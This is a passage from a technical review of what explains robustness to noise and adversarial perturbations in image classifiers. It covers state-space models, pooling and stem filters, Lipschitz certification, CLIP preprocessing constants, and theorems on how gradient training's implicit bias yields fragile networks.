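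Earlier studies of state-space models compared published checkpoints, and the rankings depend on the test. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, found that VMamba, a pure state-space network, and MambaVision, a hybrid, lost less accuracy under common corruptions than Swin and ConvNeXt. When they blanked out half of each image's patches, the smallest versions scored 91.1% for Swin, 86.5% for VMamba, 70.1% for ConvNeXt and 61.8% for MambaVision. At the next size up, MambaVision overtook ConvNeXt, by 76.1% to 74.4%. But it did worse than both Swin and VMamba at all three sizes tested, so a hybrid's robustness need not fall between that of the two kinds of network it combines.

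*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found VMamba more robust to adversarial attacks than transformers, but this advantage scaled poorly to larger models. The paper also reports that the gradients of one of VMamba's parameters are difficult to estimate during attacks. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect weak attacks, a problem AutoAttack was built to expose.

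### Changing a network after training

Training a new network for every swap takes a lot of compute. Disabling part of a trained network takes less, but it measures something different, because the remaining layers learned to work with the disabled part, whereas a network trained without it could have learned to compensate.

A further problem is that disabling a layer doesn't always show how much its computation matters. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of one attention or state-space layer with its average over a set of images and measured the loss of accuracy. As a control, they made a change of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer corresponded to what the layer had computed. In MambaVision's smallest version, disabling the layer that looked most important lowered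 accuracy by 1.13 points and the control lowered it by 1.29, so the score mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at that position. In DeiT-S the method did detect what the layer computed, as disabling a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did.

On images with Gaussian noise, disabling some early Mamba layers lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 points more than the control did. With blur and JPEG compression, the control usually lowered accuracy more where the two differed. On clean images, disabling all the attention layers lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, and disabling all the Mamba layers lowered it by 3.9. But the attention layers always come last within a stage, so Kousar and Zia could not separate the effect of layer type from that of depth.

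Controlling where a transformer attends tests attention's role more directly. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) began with a small transformer pretrained on 100 ImageNet categories. Some new networks started from its weights. Others started from random weights and learned to copy only its attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other. The copied maps were nearly exact, about 97 times closer to the original's than the maps of the networks that started from its weights. Yet the copying networks initially kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy on shifted images.

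Much of that shortfall came from the training recipe. A rule based on clean accuracy had stopped some runs early, and across 15 runs the share of accuracy kept correlated at 0.978 with the epoch at which training stopped. When Ponnock let the three copying networks finish their schedules, the gap fell below the study's threshold of one percentage point for two of them, while the attention maps hardly changed. Ponnock then added a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. The penalty moved the maps by half the distance between the two groups of networks but had no detectable effect on robustness. This is evidence against inferring a transformer's robustness from its attention maps. The experiment doesn't test whether having attention affects robustness, because all of these networks used it.

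## What can be proved about robustness from the structure alone

Component swaps test particular networks trained in particular ways, while a theorem can cover networks that nobody has trained. How much a theorem supports a structural explanation depends on its assumptions. Some theorems hold for every setting of an architecture's weights. Others hold only if the weights have a certain property, so a structural explanation based on them also needs evidence that training produces that property across the stated range of training recipes.

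Kim and colleagues present theorems of both sorts. They studied robustness to Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every colour value, and found four design choices that correlated with greater robustness: larger filters or patches in the stem (the network's first layer), lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and supervised vision transformers instead of CLIP ones. Their proofs are meant to explain these correlations causally.

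### Rank changes among 1,174 checkpoints

Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 checkpoints from the timm library on ImageNet photographs with and without noise. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They ranked the models on both versions and measured robustness by the change in rank. A model that moves from 50th to 20th place under noise has a change of −30, so lower is better. They then compared vision transformers that shared a training recipe but differed in patch size or resolution. The table shows some of these matched groups, with accuracy in percent.

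| ViT-B version | Patch size | Resolution | Clean | With noise | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 16 | 224 | 79.2 | 62.2 | −375 |
| ImageNet only | 32 | 224 | 74.9 | 58.4 | −506 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | 8 | 224 | 85.8 | 73.5 | −27 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | 16 | 224 | 84.5 | 71.2 | −65 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | 32 | 224 | 80.7 | 65.3 | −327 |
| ImageNet-21k, original ViT recipe | 16 | 224 | 81.8 | 60.9 | −90 |
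| ImageNet-21k, original ViT recipe | 16 | 384 | 84.2 | 54.9 | +355 |

The case for larger patches depends on measuring robustness by change in rank. In every matched group, the model with larger patches was less accurate on noisy images. In the ImageNet-21k group, models with larger patches also lost more accuracy, falling by 12.3, 13.3 and 15.4 points for patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Kim and colleagues argue that a change in rank counts the models that a model overtakes because they lose accuracy faster. But a model that starts in 1,075th place can overtake far more models than one that starts in 145th, so rank changes are hard to compare between models with different clean accuracy.

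The evidence that lower resolution improves robustness to noise is stronger. In all 12 matched pairs, the higher-resolution model lost more accuracy under noise, and in nine of them it was less accurate on noisy images despite being more accurate on clean ones.

Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller datasets (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars), with five seeds per setting, and added noise only at test time. Larger stem kernels and lower resolutions both raised accuracy on noisy images. Because the training recipe stayed the same, these results are better evidence for large kernels than the checkpoints are, although they cover only one recipe.

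### Average and max pooling

Pooling replaces a small window of values with a single number and has no weights to learn. Suppose the window holds $k$ values $S_1,\dots,S_k$, and each receives independent noise $\eta_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the average is the average of the noise, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\right) = \frac{1}{k^2}\cdot k\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

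Taking the maximum of noisy values adds an upward bias. If $S_j$ is the largest clean value, the noisy maximum is at least $S_j + \eta_j$, which equals $S_j$ on average. The expected noisy maximum is therefore at least the clean maximum, and it is strictly greater if noise sometimes makes another value the largest.

If four equal inputs each carry independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a mean squared error of 0.01/4 = 0.0025. The largest of four independent standard normal numbers is 1.03 on average, so max pooling gives a result about 0.10 too high on average. Its mean squared error is 0.0155, about six times that of averaging. Reading one fixed position, as some networks do when they shrink the grid, gives a mean squared error of 0.01.

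The difference is smaller when one input is much larger than the rest, because max pooling then almost always picks that input. The bias disappears and the mean squared error falls to 0.01. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a share $q$ of pixels black or white, biases even the average, by $q(\tfrac{1}{2}-\bar{x})$ for a patch of brightness $\bar{x}$.

Averaging also limits the effect of some adversarial changes. If an attacker changes the four inputs by $d$ in $\ell_2$ norm, the average moves by at most $d/2$, while the maximum can move by $d$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit this advantage disappears, because raising all four inputs by $\epsilon$ raises both the average and the maximum by $\epsilon$.

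These results hold for any network weights, provided that the noise entering the pooling layer is independent and equally strong at every position. In ResNet-50, however, a convolution comes before pooling, and neighbouring outputs of its 7×7 filters share 35 of their 49 input pixels. Their noise is therefore correlated, and averaging removes less of it. If the noise in every pair of pooled inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the example would be 0.00625 instead of 0.0025. The correlation depends on the learned filters, so training affects how much a real network gains from pooling.

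Kim and colleagues tested the prediction by changing only the pooling step in ResNet-50's stem. The table gives percent test accuracy on noisy images, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Max pooling | One fixed position | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Everyday objects | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

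Average pooling did best on all five datasets, although its lead on birds was smaller than the spread between seeds. The theorem predicts the order of the other two methods less well. For equal inputs, max pooling has a larger error than reading a fixed position, but the two gave similar accuracy on most datasets. In ResNet-50-D, a variant with a different stem, average pooling raised noisy accuracy by 0.5 to 13.3 points while clean accuracy changed by −1.6 to +1.1 points, so a general improvement in recognition does not explain the gain.

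A related experiment is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems. Kim and colleagues compared four ResNet variants and attributed the differences mainly to how each one shrinks its internal grid. ResNet-C and ResNet-D have the same stem, but D averages neighbouring positions while C skips every second one. On noisy aircraft photographs, D scored 30.4% and C scored 26.1%. ResNet-S, which skips positions like C but has a stem twice as wide, scored 5.5%. Most of the gap between D and S appears when the stem widens, not when the pooling changes. The same is true on three of the other four datasets.

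### Larger filters in the stem

A filter with weights $w_i$ turns independent noise into $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$, which has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. If a $k \times k$ filter simply averages its inputs, each of its $k^2$ weights equals $1/k^2$, and the noise variance falls to

$$\sigma^2 \cdot k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{k^4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

Going from 16×16 to 32×32 would thus divide it by four.

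Kim and colleagues extend this result to other low-pass filters, meaning filters that keep gradual changes across an image and suppress rapid ones. Let $\hat{K}_k(\omega)$ be the filter's response to a wave pattern of frequency $\omega$. Their theorem assumes that positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$, the same for every $k$, satisfy

$$|\hat{K}_k(\omega)| \le (1+\beta k\|\omega\|)^{-1-\delta}$$

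By Parseval's identity, the sum of the squared weights equals the average squared response over all frequencies. More frequencies lie at a distance $r$ from zero as $r$ grows, which adds a factor of $r$. Up to a constant, the sum is therefore at most

$$\int_0^{\infty} \frac{r\,dr}{(1+\beta k r)^{2+2\delta}} = \frac{1}{2\delta(1+2\delta)\,\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{k^2}$$

Only the last factor depends on the kernel size.

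The assumption fails for many weights that the architecture allows. A filter of any size with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere passes on all the noise. The assumption also fails for random initial weights. Engineers usually give them a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the squared weights add up to about the same total for a 16×16 filter as for a 32×32 one. The benefit appears only if training makes the filters smooth. Kim and colleagues checked their assumption on simple averaging filters and Gaussian blurs, but not on learned stems.

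Studies of learned filters suggest that the assumption often fails and that the training recipe matters. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) examined VGG11, an older convolutional network, after training on ImageNet. The filters had become mostly low-frequency in every layer except the first, the layer the theorem concerns.

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), networks trained on images with Gaussian noise lacked high-frequency filters in their first layer. They were more robust but less accurate on clean images, possibly because they had discarded useful detail. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of each image, kept these filters and were still fairly insensitive to high-frequency noise. A low-pass first layer is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness.

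Adversarial training may also produce smoother stems. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found smoother first-layer filters in an adversarially trained ResNet-20 than in an ordinary one. But its frequency analysis flattened each filter's weights into a single row, mixing colour channels and image rows, so it is only a rough guide to spatial frequency.

The corresponding theorem about resolution does not depend on learned weights. If software smooths an image while shrinking it by a factor $s$ in each direction, the noise variance per pixel falls roughly as $1/s^2$. Going from 384×384 to 224×224 leaves about 34% of the variance. This applies only to noise present before resizing. Noise added afterwards has the same variance per pixel at both resolutions.

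### From one layer to the whole network

Less noise after one layer does not guarantee better predictions, because later layers may rely on small differences between that layer's outputs. Suppose two neighbouring averages have clean values of 1.00 and 0.98, each with noise of standard deviation 0.05. If the next layer subtracts one from the other and multiplies the result by ten, the signal is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. The averaging reduced the noise as the theorem predicts, but the noise in the next layer's output is still more than three times as large as the signal.

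Filtering can also remove some of the signal. If the four inputs to a pooling window are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with noise of 0.1 on each, their average is 0.25 with noise of 0.05, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Max pooling keeps the value of 1 with noise of 0.1, a ratio of 10. Averaging is better for flat regions and worse for isolated details, so the better method depends on what the network's later layers use.

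Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves the distance between every pair of images only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image or reverses its sign. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other. An averaging filter has more than one non-zero weight and cannot enlarge any difference between images, so it must shrink some differences, which may include those that distinguish one category from another.

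Kim and colleagues' results also show that gains from separate layers need not add up. When they extended average pooling from the stem to every shrinking step of ResNet-50, accuracy on noisy images changed by less than a percentage point on each dataset.

### Lipschitz bounds

If each layer of a network magnifies changes by at most its Lipschitz constant, the whole network magnifies them by at most the product of those constants. Brau and colleagues note that this product takes little computation but is usually far larger than the network's true constant. For example, one layer might double horizontal changes and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, which makes the product 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

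Any network made of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLU has a finite Lipschitz constant for every setting of its weights, but that constant can be large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 between the top two category scores, which fell to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. With a constant of 1, the same margin would have guaranteed the prediction up to a distance of about 7.2, so the network's actual constant must be at least 100.

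Architectures that fix the constant at 1 avoid this problem, but their certified accuracy still depends on the margins that training produces. The table compares two such architectures on CIFAR-10, using results from Hu and colleagues. The last three columns give the percentage of images that a network classifies correctly and can certify at each $\ell_2$ limit.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Limit 0.14 | Limit 0.28 | Limit 0.42 |
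|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, same size, extra generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

LipNeXt leads AOL by nine points at the smallest limit and trails it by almost six at the largest, although both networks have the same bound. Adding artificially generated images to LipNeXt's training data raises its score at the largest limit by 11.6 points, which puts it ahead of AOL. The architecture makes certification possible, but here, which network certifies more images at that limit depends on the training data.

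Randomised smoothing gives a bound that requires no condition on the weights. For any base classifier, let $p(x)$ be the probability that it chooses a given category when image $x$ receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. The difference between the values of $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ for two categories therefore changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, which leads to Cohen and colleagues' formula for the certified radius. This bound is the same for all architectures, so any difference in how many images they certify must come from how well the trained networks classify noisy images.

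### Two theorems about attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that ordinary self-attention with any non-trivial weights has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. When one patch's vector is zero, its query matches all keys equally, and it receives a plain average of the other patches' values. A small change to that vector shifts the attention weights towards some patches. The effect on the output grows with the variance of the other patches, so if they are ten times as spread out, the output is about a hundred times as sensitive.

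This doesn't show that transformers are less robust on photographs, because pixel values are limited. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, although known bounds grow with the number of patches and the size of their vectors. The practical consequence is for certification, where Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz-based guarantees at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

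Another theorem seems to favour transformers. Every attention output is a weighted average with positive weights. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeating such averaging eventually removes all differences between patches, whatever the queries and keys. The attention step is therefore always a low-pass filter, so one might expect transformers to filter out noise.

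A full transformer block, however, also multiplies the values by learned weights and adds its input back through a shortcut. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) analysed a simplified block with both parts and the same attention weights in every layer. If attention multiplies a pattern across the patches by $a$, and the learned value and output weights multiply a feature by $h$, the block multiplies the combination of that pattern and feature by $1+ha$.

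The value of $a$ is 1 for a uniform pattern. Suppose it is 0.2 for a detailed one. With $h = 0.5$, each block multiplies the uniform pattern by 1.5 and the detailed one by 1.1, so the patches become more alike. With $h = -0.9$, the factors are 0.1 and 0.82, so the uniform pattern shrinks faster than the detailed one. The same architecture can therefore smooth or sharpen, depending on the learned weights.

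Dovonon and colleagues found that patches became more alike with depth in several transformers trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small one trained on CIFAR. Even where this smoothing occurs, it reduces differences between patches, after noise within each patch has already passed through the stem.

### Normalisation constants and CLIP

Kim and colleagues trace CLIP's sensitivity to noise to its preprocessing constants, specifically the spread $s$ by which software divides each colour channel. CLIP models use spreads of 0.26 to 0.28, while many supervised vision transformers use 0.5, one of the so-called Inception constants. If the network after this step has a Lipschitz constant of $L_z$, a change $\eta$ to the pixels can alter the output $F$ by at most

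$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|_2 \le \frac{L_z}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|_2$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three spreads. Replacing 0.5 with CLIP's smallest value, 0.2613, raises the bound by a factor of 1.91. Noise of 0.1 then enters the network as 0.38 instead of 0.2.

The inequality holds for any weights with a finite $L_z$, but the factor of 1.91 assumes that $L_z$ is the same in both cases. A network trained with smaller spreads could cancel the difference by learning smaller weights in the first layer. A larger upper bound also does not imply that the network is more sensitive.

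In the comparison of public checkpoints, four supervised versions of ViT-B/16 rose by 65 to 375 places in the ranking under noise, and four CLIP versions fell by 74 to 158. The CLIP versions fell partly because they had started so high. Their accuracy under noise, 67.1% to 71.2%, was within the supervised versions' range of 60.9% to 74.5%.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP checkpoints on the five small datasets, once with CLIP's constants and once with Inception's. The Inception constants gave higher accuracy on noisy images in all 30 comparisons. The table shows test accuracy on noisy pet photographs, in percent. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

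| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | CLIP constants | Inception constants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION data | 54.0 | 75.6 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, average of all six | 67.2 | 79.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 72.7 | 75.2 |

With CLIP's own constants, the six CLIP models trail the average of the two supervised models, which use Inception constants, by about 24 points. Changing the CLIP models' constants recovers 12 of those points. Neither attention nor the pretraining objective can by itself explain those 12 points, because all the networks use attention and each CLIP model started from the same pretrained weights under both sets of constants.

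Kim and colleagues also examined the one architectural difference they identified, an extra normalisation layer in CLIP's transformers. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with and without the layer, then tested both versions on noisy images. The correct category was among the top five guesses 76.1% of the time with the layer and 69.0% without it, so the layer does not appear to cause the weakness.

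Their evidence against the pretrained weights as a cause is less convincing. They replaced individual blocks of a CLIP model with blocks from a supervised one and found only small improvements. But blocks from separately trained networks may not work well together, so this is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining. Their figures for this experiment also appear to contain an error, because the 70.2% result labelled as using Inception constants matches the one reported elsewhere for CLIP's constants.

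Preprocessing alone does not fully explain even the recovered half. The bound changes by the same factor of 1.91 for the supervised models, yet their noisy accuracy changed by a point or less. The effect of the constants therefore depends on the pretrained weights, and both are part of the training recipe. The masked autoencoder's low score with the Inception constants also suggests that pretraining has a large effect of its own.

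Some of CLIP's improvement may come from more successful fine-tuning. On aircraft photographs, the Inception constants raised one CLIP model's accuracy on noisy images from 49.7% to 69.5%, but its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 67.3% to 79.2%.

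## How training chooses among the functions an architecture can compute

A network can usually classify its training data perfectly with many different settings of its weights, some far more robust than others. An architecture may therefore be able to compute a robust function that training never finds. Researchers call a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias. This bias depends on the loss, the optimiser and the initial weights, which are part of the training recipe, but also on the architecture, which shapes the gradients.

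### Two points and a straight line

Suppose a training set has only two points, (1, 0) in class A and (−1, 0) in class B. A linear classifier chooses A when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and B when it is negative, and training has brought $w_1$ to 1. Both points have a second coordinate of zero, so the classifier gets them right whatever $w_2$ is, and $w_2$ does not appear in the average logistic loss:

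$$L = \log(1+e^{-w_1}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 0$$

Gradient descent therefore leaves $w_2$ at its initial value. That value tilts the boundary between the classes, and the distance from either point to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w_1|}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+w_2^2}}$$

With $w_2 = 0$ the distance is 1, the largest possible. With $w_2 = 3$ it is about 0.32, and an attacker can reach the boundary by moving (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3). Both cases have the same architecture and perfect clean accuracy. The difference in distance comes from the initialisation scheme or, if the scheme draws $w_2$ at random, from the seed.

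Longer training helps, because $w_1$ keeps growing and the boundary slowly straightens. But $w_1$ grows only as the logarithm of training time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $w_2 = 3$, the distance reaches 0.9 after about 5,000 steps and 0.99 after about 14 billion steps.

Weight decay works much faster. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda \approx 0.27$, the gradients of the decay term and the original loss with respect to $w_1$ cancel at $w_1 = 1$, so only $w_2$ changes. At the same learning rate, $w_2$ falls from 3 to 0.77 after 50 steps and 0.20 after 100, and the distance rises from 0.32 to 0.79 and then 0.98.

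### Directions that the training data leave unused

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons. Their training data have $d$ coordinates but do not vary at all in $\ell$ directions. Training changes only the first layer, and its weights in those $\ell$ directions receive no gradient. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$ and an input activates $k$ neurons, the network's gradient $g$ in the unused directions very probably satisfies

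$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2m}} \;\le\; \|g\|_2 \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

If digit images have 784 pixels but vary in only 32 directions, half the neurons are active, and $\beta$ has its usual value of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the gradient lies between 0.49 and 0.98. Initial weights a tenth as large would make the gradient a tenth as large. Weight decay shrinks it by the same factor per step as in the linear example.

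Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 directions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the decision boundary further from the digits, both for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to the unused directions. They made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 directions, so reducing the initial weights removes only one source of fragility. Unlike the projected digits, real images vary at least a little in nearly every direction. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance, and the others share the remaining 10%.

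A large gradient does not guarantee that a small change to the input will alter the prediction. Melamed and colleagues prove in a second theorem that such a change exists, but the theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. In the digit example, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons. They attribute the condition to their method of proof.

### A robust network exists, but training finds a fragile one

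In the linear example, endless training would eventually find the most robust boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that with a hidden layer it can lead to a fragile network instead. They studied two-class networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\, w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. The training inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, so two of them are at most $2\sqrt{d}$ apart, and the best one can hope for is a network that withstands changes of a size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

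Their first theorem shows that such a network exists if the inner product of any two training inputs is at most $cd$ in absolute value, for some $c<1$, and there is at least one neuron per training input. Some setting of the weights then classifies every training input correctly and withstands any change of size up to $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt{d}$. In this network, each neuron responds to a single training input.

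The second theorem concerns what training finds. It builds on earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky on gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss has classified all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_{\theta} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_iN(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

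where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases and $y_i$ is 1 or −1. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, although it may not be one. Training thus tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights give the greatest distance to the boundary, but with a hidden layer the two goals can conflict.

An example from Vardi and colleagues, here with $d = 100$, shows the conflict. The 100 training inputs are split evenly between two classes, and each has one coordinate equal to 10 and zeros elsewhere. Both networks have one neuron for each training input, with an output weight of 1 or −1 to match that input's class.

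| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron $j$ computes | $\max(0,\ 0.2x_j - 1)$ | $\max(0,\ 0.1x_j)$ |
| Output on the training inputs | 1 or −1, all correct | 1 or −1, all correct |
| Sum of squared parameters | 204 | 101 |
| Length of change needed to reach the boundary | at least 5 | about 1.4 |

Network B has smaller parameters, but each of its neurons is on the verge of activating on the other 99 inputs. Adding 0.4 to the 50 coordinates of the opposite class, a change of length 2.8, lowers the output for a positive input from 1 to $1 - 50 \times 0.04 = -1$. The same change leaves network A's neurons for those coordinates at zero. As $d$ grows, the distance from an input to the decision boundary stays near 1.4 for B but grows as $\sqrt{d}/2$ for A.

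The general theorem assumes that each class makes up at least a fraction $c$ of the $m$ training inputs and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. If $p$ is the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring sign, $m$ may be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$. Then at every KKT point a single vector $z = \eta\sum_i y_ix_i$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, reverses the prediction for every training input when an attacker subtracts it from positive inputs or adds it to negative ones. The proof has four steps:

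1. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. Neurons with positive output weights contain positive inputs with a plus sign and negative inputs with a minus sign, and the other neurons have the reverse.
2. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the output on every one of them is exactly 1 or −1.
3. Subtracting $z$ from a positive input never raises the signal into a neuron with a positive output weight, and it raises the signal into every neuron with a negative one. Some of those neurons may start below their threshold, but the conditions limit how far below. The first part of the change brings them all to the threshold, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.
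4. The sum of $m$ nearly orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$ has length of about $\sqrt{md}$, and $\eta$ needs to be only of order $1/(cm)$. Multiplying the two gives the length of $z$.

The result holds for any number of neurons and any initial weights from which training reaches a low loss. When Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons in experiments, the length of $z$ needed barely changed.

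This fragility has a different source from that in the linear example, where weights that training never changes stay large compared with the others. At a KKT point, every weight vector is a sum of training inputs and so has no component outside their span. The fragility comes instead from how the network combines the inputs. A smaller initialisation can reduce the fragility in the linear example, but in the limit of endless training it has no effect on the fragility at a KKT point.

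### New test data and finer labels

The theorem covers only attacks on the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to unseen data and to training sets with more examples than the number of input coordinates, $d$. The inputs come from $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt{d}$, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. If the clusters average at least $(\ln d)^2$ training examples each (about 48 when $d = 1{,}000$), every KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, changing the inputs by a distance of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses nearly all of these predictions, even though another network of the same form withstands changes of up to $\sqrt{d}/8$.

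The robust network again uses one neuron per cluster, so near any input it is sensitive to only one cluster's direction, whereas the trained network is sensitive to all $k$ directions at once, much like a linear classifier. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust. The data are therefore sufficient for a robust classifier, but the implicit bias of gradient training keeps the network from learning one.

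Training with finer labels can remove this fragility. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that, on similar data with orthogonal centres and small initial weights, gradient descent makes each neuron represent a nearly equal average of cluster centres, which again leaves the network vulnerable to changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. But when the training labels identify the cluster instead of just the class, a two-layer ReLU network learns the clusters separately, and the two-class classifier built from it withstands changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates and $k = 100$ clusters, and ignoring constant factors, these changes have size 10 with class labels and 100 with cluster labels. Fragility in this setting is therefore a property of the trained weights and depends on how the network is trained. Most datasets lack cluster labels, but Li and colleagues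 also report that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Vulnerability before training

Other theorems establish adversarial vulnerability in untrained networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most inputs $x$ of dimension $d$, a change of Euclidean norm about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. For an image, the norm of the whole change is then about the size of one typical pixel value. The network's output is small and its gradient stays above a fixed size near $x$, so following the gradient for a short distance moves the output across zero.

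Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a related conclusion for a wider range of architectures. A single neuron illustrates it. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with $d$ inputs weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Random changes of size $\epsilon$ mostly cancel and alter the output by about $\epsilon$, but an attacker can match every change to the sign of its weight and alter it by

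$$d \cdot \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

At initialisation, the same growth holds for any stack of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU, almost regardless of how the layers connect, though the theorem does not cover shortcut connections. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 images would multiply the effect by seven. Average pooling reduces it, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on pooling.

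Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether training removes the effect by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256×256 by copying pixels, and training a similar convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but vulnerability still grew roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. Stronger adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it, but somewhat reduced accuracy. Copying pixels adds many directions in which the training images never vary, so weights left over from initialization may explain part of the growth. However, the trend was similar when they shrank high-resolution photographs to different sizes.

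Theorems about random weights describe networks before training, so they can't explain on their own why a trained network is fragile. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. They suggest that networks may partly return to their initial behaviour away from the training data.

### Width, depth and initialisation

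Whether a wider or deeper network is more robust depends on the initial weights and on how far training moves them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measured how much a network's output changes, on average, under a small random change to the input. They first analysed lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, their upper bounds on this sensitivity are, up to constant factors:

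| Initialisation | Variance of hidden weights | Bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| He | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{o/d}$ |
| LeCun | $1/m$ | the same, multiplied by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{L-2}$ |

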